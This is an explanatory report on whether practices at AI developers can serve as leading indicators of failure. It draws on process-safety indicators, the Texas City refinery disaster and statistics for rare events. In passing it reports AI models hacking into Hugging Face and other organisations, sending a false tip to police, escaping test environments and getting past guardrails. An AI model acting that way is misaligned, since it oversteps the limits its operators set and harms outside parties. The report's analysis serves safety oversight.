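# Leading indicators of unsafe AI development practice before any incident occurs

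## Leading indicators and the shortage of accident data in AI

A leading indicator of safety is a measure used to judge whether a failure is becoming more likely before it happens. Operators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites use such measures because an accident reveals a failed safeguard only after harm has occurred. Similarly, some of what an advanced AI developer does, or neglects to do, may show that an accident is becoming more likely while there is still time to act. However, there are few records of AI accidents with which to test whether any particular practice is a reliable indicator.

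Serious incidents have nonetheless occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). By the end of that month its rival Anthropic had said that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). "Before any incident" therefore means that someone observes an indicator before a particular failure, not that the industry has had none. A sign observed in March is a leading indicator of a failure in July, even at a company that has failed before.

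### Basic terms

A taxi firm illustrates most of the vocabulary. The number of crashes its cars had last year is a lagging indicator, a measure of harm or failure that has already happened. The share of its cars overdue for a brake check is a leading indicator. The brakes and a rule against driving more than ten hours a day are both controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that prevent a failure or limit its effects. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a later control worked. For example, a driver runs a red light when nobody is crossing. Exposure is how much hazardous activity an organisation carries out, and therefore how many chances it has to fail. The taxi firm's exposure is the number of miles its cars drive. A firm with twice as many crashes as its competitor but four times the mileage has half as many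 crashes per mile.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

Safety specialists disagree about which indicators are leading and which are lagging. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, defines a leading indicator as a routine check that people are carrying out key safety tasks as intended, and a lagging indicator as a measure showing that a desired safety outcome was not achieved. By that definition, a near miss can count as lagging because some control has already failed. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009)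 examined this guide and an inquiry report on a refinery explosion and found that neither used the two terms consistently. He concluded that the label matters little so long as the measure shows how well the controls are working. Specifying the failure of concern removes much of the confusion. For example, running a red light follows a driver's lapse but precedes any crash, so a count of red lights run is a leading indicator for someone worried about crashes.

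These terms are also ambiguous in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent (a system that acts by itself to pursue a goal) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not the incident affects anyone outside. It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and harms nobody is a near miss in the everyday sense but a full incident under the agencies' definition, so two companies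 with identical histories could report quite different numbers of incidents.

### Why accident records say little about AI developers

The first difficulty is that accidents may be too rare to measure as a rate. Hopkins argues that a count is useful when the events happen often enough to give a rate. If years can pass without one, there is no meaningful annual rate, and a single occurrence does not show that safety is getting worse. Other industries address this by combining data across sites. A single site may go many years without a death, but a regulator can still calculate a fatality rate for the whole industry. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, so combining their data helps little, and even an indicator with no predictive value could match their outcomes by chance.

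Those companies also keep changing the hazard they are trying to control. In a chemical plant, the hazard stays much the same from year to year while the safeguards wear out. An AI developer can become less safe without changing its safeguards, because its next model is better at getting past them. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, AI executives said that models often get past guardrails by a technique that may never have occurred to a human (Mills, 2026). A clean record with earlier models is therefore weak evidence that a new model is safe.

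The gravest AI failures may also happen only once. HSE observes that chance alone often determines whether a system failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome, so a run of minor outcomes may reflect luck. In most industries, a catastrophic accident eventually happens somewhere, and everyone else learns from it. But some of the failures that worry AI researchers most, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

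Even the AI failures that have happened reach the public record unevenly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several public databases that collect reports of them, including the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into such a database as a funnel. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and pass that record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its scope. If each of these six filters let through seven cases in ten, only about 12 in 100 would reach the database. Those that do are disproportionately dramatic, public and in English. If a model escapes its test environment inside a company and harms no one, the case is unlikely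 to appear.

Even after an incident is reported, people may disagree about how severe it was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten incidents across ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the result gives little support for ranking companies by the severity of their past failures.

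Legal duties to report cover only part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But deceptive behaviour by a model counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to AI models that exceed their limits, finds that nearly every incident it examines appears to fall outside the California statute, though it leaves the final reading to lawyers. European Union law requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The White House put an official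 in charge of designing a federal reporting process only in October 2026, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Hoefer also notes that companies have a reason to hold back, because a candid account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time helps a plaintiff as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. By Hoefer's account, the company detected this in late September and the police heard of it in early October, so a record of Anthropic's incidents compiled in August would have omitted it. Matias and Zhang write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that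 nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for offences that never enter the statistics, and *Deviant Machines* treats it as a structural feature of the AI record. One dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

AI developers do have events to count. Mills reported that in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many were not public, and most had caused no known harm. Some came from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. By Hopkins's reasoning, events this frequent could be used to calculate a proper rate, but public records of them with consistent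 definitions and a measure of exposure are scarce.

The number of misbehaviour episodes a company records depends on how many tests it runs, and Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Misbehaviour in 1% of 300,000 runs comes to 3,000 episodes, while a company that ran a tenth as many tests would record 300 with models that were no better behaved. Rates can also mislead, because they depend on the type of test. Anthropic's published figures for its Opus 5.5 model include attempts to escape a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs, but those runs were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. Comparing that figure with another company's rate from ordinary tests would be meaningless.

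### What outsiders can see and what only insiders can see

If there is little to learn from past accidents, evaluators can look at how a developer works, though what they can see depends on whether they are inside or outside the company. Outsiders can read its safety framework, the published rules for what it will test and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. They can also read the system card, which is published with a model and describes its tests and behaviour, and any reports from outside testers. They can notice when senior safety staff leave and listen to what current and former employees say in public. Most outside assessments, including many of the scorecards that compare AI companies, draw heavily on this material.

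Brundage and colleagues regard such material as valuable but insufficient. It rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether the result would hold elsewhere, and a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Sometimes outsiders can see only that a safeguard exists. For example, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, reports that the details of the agreement's implementation and use are unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies use it every week or have never used it.

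Only insiders can see how well the controls are working. They can find out what share of the models' activity is checked by people or automated monitors, and they can count unanswered alerts and overdue fixes. In the taxi firm, the equivalents would be the maintenance log and the pile of unread complaints, rather than the safety policy on its website.

Even inside a company, a warning sign can fail to reach anyone with the authority to act on it. HSE remarks that failures discovered after a major incident often surprise senior managers who had sincerely believed that the controls were working. Similarly, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team observed warning signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders handling the response in early July.

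Independent auditors could share some of this knowledge with outsiders. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to material including training processes, governance records and staff interviews, on terms that protect trade secrets. They also warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as models and the surrounding software change, while governance and safety culture change more slowly and suit periodic review. The documents outsiders can most easily read, such as safety frameworks, largely describe what a company intends to do, while the measures closest to the controls are private and go out of date quickly.

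### Good practice, effective practice and predictive signs

Even when an outsider can see a practice clearly, three questions remain: whether the practice is good, whether it causes fewer failures, and whether observing it in a company predicts fewer failures there. Discussions of safety often confuse these questions. Hopkins's discussion of equipment tests in hazardous plants is an example where the answers differ.

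Testing safety alarms on schedule is good practice at a plant, but it reduces accidents only if someone repairs the alarms that fail. On-time testing can also be a poor predictor of accidents. Hopkins points out that a plant can fall behind on its tests while all its equipment works perfectly, and that a scrupulous plant can test on time and find that many items fail. If one plant tests every alarm by the due date and a fifth of them fail, while its neighbour tests only 80% on time and finds one failure in a hundred, an outsider who saw only the punctuality figures would think the first plant was safer, and would probably be wrong.

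An indicator can also predict failure without causing it. A plant that is short of staff may fall behind on tests, repairs and training. Its overdue tests might then be quite a good warning of an accident, even if the missed tests did little damage themselves. An order to catch up on testing alone would reduce the number of overdue tests but leave most of the danger in place.

Engineers can judge whether a practice is good by reasoning about its purpose. Learning whether it prevents failures requires comparing outcomes with and without it, other things being equal. Learning whether it predicts failures requires measuring it at a number of organisations in advance and recording which ones later fail. AI has very little evidence about prediction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI safety incidents as nascent and centred on causes and general patterns,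 whereas forecasting incidents is an established practice in other safety-critical fields.

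## What it takes to show that an indicator predicts failure

An indicator has some predictive validity if organisations with bad readings later fail more often than the others. This is hard to check when failures are rare and there are only a handful of companies, because almost any result could be due to chance.

### How far one warning sign should move an estimate

Two numbers describe how well a yes-or-no warning sign predicts failure. Sensitivity is the share of failing companies that showed the sign beforehand. The false alarm rate is the share of companies that did not fail but still showed the sign, out of all those that did not fail. Neither number is much use alone. For example, flagging every company would give perfect sensitivity, but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

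Suppose that 5% of companies have a serious failure in a given year. A large backlog of unanswered safety alerts appears at 80% of the companies that go on to fail and at 30% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 companies, 50 will fail, and 40 of those will have a backlog. Of the 950 that will not fail, 285 will also have one. So 40 of the 325 companies with a backlog will fail, or about 12%. A backlog therefore more than doubles the estimated risk, but seven out of eight companies that have one will not fail that year. That might justify an extra inspection, but an order to stop work would usually be unnecessary. The absence of a backlog lowers the estimated risk to about 1.5%, since only 10 of the 675 companies without one will fail.

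Dividing the sensitivity by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, here 80/30 or about 2.7. A sign with a ratio of 1 is worthless. Multiplying the odds of failure by the ratio gives the updated odds, so a 5% risk, or odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 2.7 to 19, which is again about 12%. Doctors use these ratios to interpret diagnostic tests, and *Comparing the Indian Autism Screening Questionnaire (IASQ) and the Indian Scale for Assessment of Autism (ISAA)* describes a convention in which a ratio between 1 and 5 increases the odds slightly, one between 5 and 10 moderately, and one above 10 greatly. With a ratio of 2.7, a sign can be weak evidence even though it appears before 80% of failures.

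The estimate after seeing the sign also depends heavily on the estimate before it:

| Risk before seeing the sign | Risk after a sign with a ratio of 2.7 | Risk after a sign with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 12% | 34% |
| 20% | 40% | 71% |

*Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, points out that likelihood ratios are largely independent of how common the condition is. In principle, a ratio measured in another industry could therefore apply to AI even if the two industries fail at very different rates, provided the indicator means much the same thing in both. It may not, since a backlog of alerts at a refinery may not resemble one at an AI company. Researchers would also still have to estimate the starting risk from data on AI itself.

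Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. If two signs are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, multiplying the ratios raises the estimated risk for a company that shows both from 5% to about 27%. However, signs often share a cause, such as a shortage of staff, so someone who already knows about unanswered alerts may learn little from overdue repairs. Multiplying the ratios would then overstate the risk.

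### What a clean record proves

It is hard to choose a starting risk for an accident that has never happened. AI companies had serious incidents in 2026, but none has yet had a graver failure, such as a permanent loss of human control. Suppose nine companies each operate for three years without such a failure, for a total of 27 company-years. If the true risk were 5% per company per year, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.95^27, or about 25%. A clean record of that length is therefore quite compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming.

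By the rule of three, the highest risk reasonably consistent with n trials and no events is about 3/n. A higher risk would produce a record without events less than 5% of the time, so statisticians attach 95% confidence to this limit. For 27 company-years, the limit is 3/27, or about 11% a year. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They give it for more than 30 trials, but it is still close at 27, where the exact limit is 10.5%. To bring the limit down to 1% a year, the nine companies would need 300 company-years without an event, or about 33 years each.

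The upper limit is too high to use as a best guess, though. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a more realistic estimate, which is about 1.5% for 27 company-years. The choice matters because the warning sign described above, a backlog of alerts, raises a starting risk of 1.5% to about 4%, but a starting risk of 11% to 25%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 95% limit to be cautious may backfire in later calculations. They recommend combining the record with everything else the analyst knows and keeping the whole range of uncertainty. This is sound advice, but for AI, twenty-seven clean years narrow the range so little that two analysts who began with different beliefs about the danger will probably still disagree.

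All these formulas assume that each company-year is an independent trial with the same risk. AI companies build similar systems by similar methods, so a flaw in one company's models may exist in all of them. In that case, 27 company-years amount to far fewer than 27 independent trials, and the true upper limit is higher than 11%.

### Why nine companies are too few

Suppose that a researcher ranks nine companies, the number in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from most to least dangerous. One company then fails, and it is the one ranked most dangerous. No ranking could have done better, but a random one would have done as well one time in nine, or 11% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so a single failure among nine companies can never give a significant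 result by this standard.

If two of nine companies fail, a random ranking has a 1 in 36 chance of placing those two at the top. If three fail, the chance of a perfect result by luck is 1 in 84. Both results would be significant at the 5% level, but they leave hardly any room for error. If the two companies that failed had ranked first and third, a random ranking would do at least as well in 2 cases out of 36, or 5.6%, and the result would no longer be significant.

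Luck becomes a bigger problem when researchers try many indicators at once. The institute's index has 37, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). If 37 worthless indicators each ranked nine companies at random and one company then failed, about four of the indicators would have ranked it most dangerous. Those indicators would look like perfect predictors to anyone who searched the results afterwards. A fair test requires the researcher to name the indicator before the failure.

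Researchers can learn more from each company by recording how often it fails, not only whether it fails. They can then calculate the correlation between the indicator and the failure rate, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. With nine companies, the correlation must reach 0.67 to be statistically significant, according to the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*. Only a very strong indicator would reliably reach that threshold.

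Weaker indicators can still be useful, but detecting them takes far more companies. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) classes a correlation of 0.3 as medium, by which he means that a careful observer could see the effect without statistics. He calculates that a study needs 85 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With nine companies the chance is only about 12%, so a study of that size would usually fail to detect a useful indicator of this strength. Even a correlation of 0.5, which Cohen classes as large, requires 28 cases for an 80% chance of detection.

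If the true correlation between an indicator and failure is 0.3, a study of nine companies that finds a significant positive correlation will report one of at least 0.67, more than twice the true value. Following the same nine companies for ten years would produce 90 company-years of data, but these would be less informative than data from 90 separate companies, because a company's habits are similar from one year to the next.

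Sensitivity is just as hard to estimate, because only failures provide data on it. If each company had a 5% risk of failure a year, nine companies would have roughly one failure every two years, and five failures would take about eleven years. If the sign had appeared before four of those five, the estimated sensitivity would be 80%, but with a 95% range of about 38% to 96%.

### How much of an injury rate is luck

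Luck can dominate an accident rate even where accidents are fairly common. For nearly 50 years, American companies have relied on the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) as their main measure of safety at work. It is the number of work-related injuries and illnesses for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury or illness counts if it needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge their managers. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the rate is reliable enough for these uses.

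Researchers obtained monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction organisations over 15 years. They report a total of 3.26 trillion hours, which is probably an error, since it would imply about 109 million full-time workers. For each organisation, they fitted a statistical model to past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they concluded that the rate is 96% to 98% random. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model that misses the exact rate could still help to tell a good year from a bad one. But they also found that past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, so a client who chooses a contractor by last year's rate is relying mostly on luck.

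When injuries are rare, the yearly injury rate can change a lot by chance. Take a company that works 200,000 hours a year and has a true rate of one injury a year. It has a 37% chance of a year with no injuries, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. Its recorded rate could fall to zero one year and rise to twice its true level the next without any change at the site.

Larger companies have steadier rates, but comparisons between them can still be meaningless. Hallowell and colleagues imagine one company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8, but it is impossible to tell from these records which company is safer. The 95% range for the smaller company's true rate runs from 0.69 to 2.95, which covers most of the larger company's range of 0.54 to 1.19. A company would need about 300 million hours of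 work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

This is also a problem for leading indicators, because researchers often judge them by whether they predict the injury rate. Hallowell and several of his co-authors had done so in earlier work. If most of the variation in the injury rate is due to luck, even an excellent indicator will correlate only weakly with it, and researchers may wrongly discard the indicator.

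The group also found no association between injury rates and deaths. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the group could have missed a weak link. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an indicator of minor injuries will also predict fatal ones. The same doubt would apply if AI researchers tested an indicator against frequent, minor misbehaviour by models and then relied on it to warn of a catastrophe. Hallowell and colleagues suggest frequent, standardised measurements of the safety system itself, which would at least provide enough data for stable results.

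### Errors that more data would not cure

More data reduces the role of luck, but it does not correct errors that consistently push the results in one direction. The most obvious source of such errors is unequal exposure. Suppose company A's AI agents run for 60 million hours in a year and cause 12 incidents, while company B's run for 10 million hours and cause 6. A has twice as many incidents, but only 0.2 per million hours compared with B's 0.6. If A monitors 90% of its agents' activity and B monitors 50%, a researcher who compared monitoring with the number of incidents might conclude that monitoring was useless or even harmful, although A, which monitored more, had the lower incident rate.

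Comparing rates is not enough, because hours of activity are not equally hazardous. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet has few opportunities to do damage, whereas one with passwords and open access to the internet has many. If B's agents do most of the dangerous work, its controls could be as good as A's or better. A fair comparison would need a measure of exposure that accounts for what the agents can do, and the companies would have to calculate it the same way.

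Detection bias arises when organisations that look harder for failures, or disclose more of them, appear to fail more. For example, *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) covers blood clots after 954,926 operations at 2,786 American hospitals, divided into four groups by how often they scanned patients for clots. The group that scanned least carried out 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, while the group that scanned most carried out 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. These figures are adjusted for differences in the patients' risk.

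Bilimoria and colleagues scored hospitals on features such as their size and accreditations. The highest-scoring quarter gave patients the recommended treatment to prevent clots slightly more often than the lowest-scoring quarter (95.5% of the time against 93.3%), yet recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). Someone who used clot rates to test whether the scores predicted good care would have concluded that high scores predicted bad care.

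More recent evidence shows how large the effect can be. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies of patients with serious head injuries, reports clots in 5.5% of patients where doctors scanned only those who seemed to need it. The figure was 15.1% in one study where doctors scanned patients on the seventh day, and 20.7% in another where they scanned patients twice a week. These were different groups of patients, so scanning may not account for the whole difference. Some of the extra clots may also be harmless, because according to the review, routine scanning finds more clots in the veins without reducing the number that reach the lungs.

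AI companies differ in how many of their own failures they detect. If two companies each have ten serious escapes from test environments in a year, and one detects eight while the other detects two, the more careful company will appear four times as dangerous. An indicator of good monitoring would then seem to predict failure. Researchers could reduce this bias by counting only failures that are difficult to miss, but those are also the rarest. The alternative is to search every company's logs equally thoroughly, which requires access that outsiders do not have.

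Hindsight distorts the evidence because people look for warnings mainly after something has gone wrong. Accident investigators search through old emails, complaints and test results, and they usually find something that looks like a warning. In the worked example above, an investigator who examined all 50 failures would find a backlog of alerts before 40 of them, but would not examine the 285 companies that had a backlog and no failure. The investigator could therefore estimate the sensitivity well but not the false alarm rate, and the likelihood ratio requires both.

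The same gap limits what researchers can learn from the warning signs that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026, before the company disclosed its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. The signs' predictive value depends on how often similar ones appeared in other months or at other companies without an incident following. Researchers can estimate this by comparing the records of companies that failed with those of similar companies that did not, using reviewers who do not know the outcomes. It is more reliable to record and date the warnings before anyone knows the outcome.

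Finally, a rating may already reflect the failures it is supposed to predict. The institute's index scores documented harms, among other things, according to eWeek. Suppose a company has an accident in March and a rater lowers its score in April. If a researcher then compares the April rating with that year's accidents, the rating will seem to have predicted the accident that caused the low score. Researchers can avoid this error by using only ratings published before the failure.

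A rating that includes past incidents could predict later ones even if its other components, such as the marks for governance and published policies, had no predictive value. This can happen even when the rating was made before the failures it is tested against. Companies that have failed before may be more likely to fail again, perhaps because they still have the same weaknesses or because they do more hazardous work. A researcher can check for this by removing the past incidents from the rating and testing whether the rest still predicts failure. The full rating should also predict better than a list of the companies that failed last year, since anyone can compile that list without assessing safety practices.

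## Process safety indicators and the evidence that they predict accidents

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. Eight months earlier, managers there had told a senior BP executive that the site's injury rate was its best ever. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded in 2007 that the low injury rate had misled BP about how well it was controlling the risk of a disaster. Regulators and industry bodies have since worked extensively on indicators meant to measure that risk directly, but there is much less research on whether those indicators predict accidents.

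### What BP was measuring

The accident happened while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any of it. The level gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into a pipe, the relief valves opened, and a geyser shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. A vapour cloud formed and caught fire, probably when a nearby diesel truck backfired. Everyone who died was in or near temporary offices that BP had placed close to the unit. According to the CSB, managers knew before the restart that the level gauge and two other instruments or valves were faulty, but nobody had repaired them.

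BP based its safety targets and bonuses mostly on injuries to individual workers, and Texas City did well by that measure. Hopkins notes that its recordable injury rate was about a third of the industry average. The rate improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce extra, although three people had died at the site that year.

Other figures were getting worse. Leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety tasks that the site had closed, such as corrections after an audit, fell from 95% to 79% over the same period, against a target of 90%. The refinery ranked 79th out of 82 in the country for equipment availability. BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but, one vice-president told the CSB, did not because injury rates had improved.

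The rise in leaks was far too large to be chance. If leaks occurred independently at a steady rate, a yearly total of about 400 would rarely vary by more than 40 either way. Better reporting could have produced some of the increase, but BP's safety plan for 2005 warned that the site was not reporting all its incidents because people feared the consequences.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP, like other companies, had treated improving injury rates as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions acceptably. BP had collected some figures that were more relevant to this risk, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the federal workplace safety regulator had also relied on injury rates, concentrating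 its inspections on sites where they were high at the expense of preventing rarer catastrophes.

Investigators examined Texas City because it exploded, so its record can't show how often leaks and unfinished safety tasks are false alarms, even if they look like obvious warnings in hindsight.

### Why low injury rates can coexist with a high risk of disaster

Process safety concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases from an industrial plant, which can kill many people at once, including some who live nearby. Engineers distinguish it from personal safety, which concerns hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time.

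The two can diverge because they depend on different controls. Handrails and seat belts prevent common injuries but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Preventing an overflow takes working gauges, sound pipes and operators who know what to do when a reading looks wrong. A company can spend heavily on preventing common injuries while the controls that prevent overflows deteriorate.

Injury statistics mainly reflect personal safety, because most injuries have nothing to do with the plant's chemical processes. Suppose a refinery has 40 recordable injuries a year, 38 from causes such as falls and vehicles, and 2 from leaks. If corroding pipes double the injuries from leaks, the total rises to 42, an increase that ordinary variation would easily hide. If a campaign against falls prevents ten injuries in the same year, the total drops to 32 even though the danger of an explosion is growing.

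Hopkins cites Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable record on injuries that kept people off work but managed its major hazards poorly and later exploded. He adds that nobody in aviation would judge the safety of an airline's planes by how often its staff were injured at work. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a fall in offensive chatbot replies as evidence that its agents were unlikely to break into other organisations' systems.

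Personal and process safety may still be somewhat related. A company that neglects one may well neglect the other, and Texas City and Longford are only two sites. Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* that indicators of workplace safety are not necessarily related to process safety. There could still be a weak link, but it would not have justified BP's decision to rely on the injury rate.

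### Pairing two measures for each control

HSE wrote its 2006 guide, HSG254, with the British chemical industry's trade association. It followed an investigation of earlier accidents at another BP refinery, at Grangemouth in Scotland. The guide's method for choosing indicators starts from a specific danger and works back to the controls that should prevent it.

Its worked example is a site that stores liquid chemicals, including petrol, methanol and sulphuric acid, in two groups of 80 tanks. Ships deliver the chemicals and road tankers take them away. The company first puts somebody in charge of the project and involves senior managers, who will have to act on the results. The team then lists what could go wrong and why. One danger is that a tank overflows, as the tower did at Texas City, and one possible cause is a faulty level gauge.

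Next, the team identifies the controls that guard against this. For overfilling, they are competent staff, clear procedures, good communication, and instruments and alarms. The team writes down what counts as success for each control. The alarms succeed if they correctly show when conditions have gone beyond safe limits. The team can then choose a lagging indicator that shows whether the control has succeeded. For the alarms, it is the number of critical instruments and alarms that fail in use or during a test.

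The team then asks which tasks staff must carry out for the control to keep working, and chooses leading indicators to check that they do. For the alarms, these are the share of tests and the share of repairs that staff complete on schedule. HSE calls the combination "dual assurance". The chosen pairs for four of the site's controls are:

| Control | Leading indicators: upkeep | Lagging indicator: results |
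|---|---|---|
| Instruments and alarms | Share of tests done on schedule; share of repairs done on schedule | Number of critical instruments and alarms that fail in use or in a test |
| Inspection and maintenance | Share of critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected; share of necessary maintenance done on time | Number of unexpected leaks from failed hoses, pumps, valves, tanks and similar equipment |
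| Staff competence | Share of staff handling transfers who have the required competence | Number of transfers that go wrong because staff lack knowledge or experience |
| Operating procedures | Share of procedures reviewed and revised on time | Number of transfers that go wrong because the procedures are wrong or unclear |

The storage site has ten such controls. With one lagging indicator and at most two leading indicators for each, its managers would track no more than 30 figures.

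Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers must hear of a problem. They might insist that staff complete every repair on schedule, or accept that a few will be late. HSE says the management team should set this limit, not the person responsible for the work. The company then has to collect and report the figures and investigate every breach. Every few years, the team should check that the indicators still match the main dangers, since new processes or staff cuts may have changed those dangers.

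The pairs are most useful when the two indicators conflict. If staff test every alarm on time but many alarms still fail, HSE concludes that the control is probably ineffective. If the upkeep figures are poor but the results are good, HSE suggests that the company is probably measuring the wrong thing. For example, it may be recording how many staff have completed general induction training instead of their competence at a particular task.

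This second inference is risky because a company would also see late repairs and no failures if its controls had begun to deteriorate but had not yet failed. A leading indicator should be most valuable at that stage, and managers who dropped it then would be discarding a true warning. Before dropping it, they could inspect a sample of the equipment with late repairs to check its condition.

The choice of indicators is also partly arbitrary. For maintenance, HSE rejects the share of inspections done on schedule, because the condition of the equipment is closer to the outcome that matters. For alarms, however, it chooses the share of tests done on schedule over the share of alarms that activate when they should. It reasons that the testing programme will cover alarm performance anyway, and the lagging indicator does pick up the failures.

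### The four tiers of API RP 754

The British method produces indicators for one site, and they may be of little use for comparing it with another. After Texas City, both the Baker panel and CSB called for measures that the whole industry could share. The result was API RP 754, a standard that the American Petroleum Institute first issued in 2010. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the engineering profession's Center for Chemical Process Safety, follows the standard's second edition of 2016. It divides indicators into four tiers:

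| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A death or an injury that keeps a worker off work; an official evacuation of the neighbourhood; a fire causing at least $100,000 of direct costs; an escape above a set quantity within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A less serious recordable injury; a fire causing between $2,500 and $100,000 of direct costs; a smaller escape |
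| 3 | Near misses and other challenges to the plant's protective systems | A process that goes beyond its safe limits without causing a serious release |
| 4 | How well the staff and management systems are working | Results of audits, management reviews and observations of staff at work |

The standard separates process safety from personal safety. If a worker falls from a ladder beside a chemical unit and misses a day's work, the injury counts only if a chemical release caused the fall.

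Common definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 let companies compare their records, but a count of events is a poor guide to how severe they were. The Texas City explosion and a $100,000 fire would each add one to the Tier 1 total. The 2016 edition added optional severity weights, which help distinguish such events. However, a site that has gone years without a Tier 1 event cannot use these weights to tell whether its risk is rising.

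The lower tiers should give earlier warning and more data, but they are harder to standardise. CCPS acknowledges that there is no definite line between Tiers 3 and 4, and that whether a measure counts as leading or lagging depends partly on how mature the company's safety programme is.

### Whether the labels matter

Hopkins, who thinks the labels "leading" and "lagging" matter little, sorts the measures in the British guide into three types. Some record safety activity, such as the share of alarm tests done on schedule. Others record what that activity finds, such as the share of alarms that fail their tests. The rest record failures in use, such as an alarm that stays silent when a tank is overflowing. He shows that test failures are a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition but a lagging one under its distinction between inputs and outcomes.

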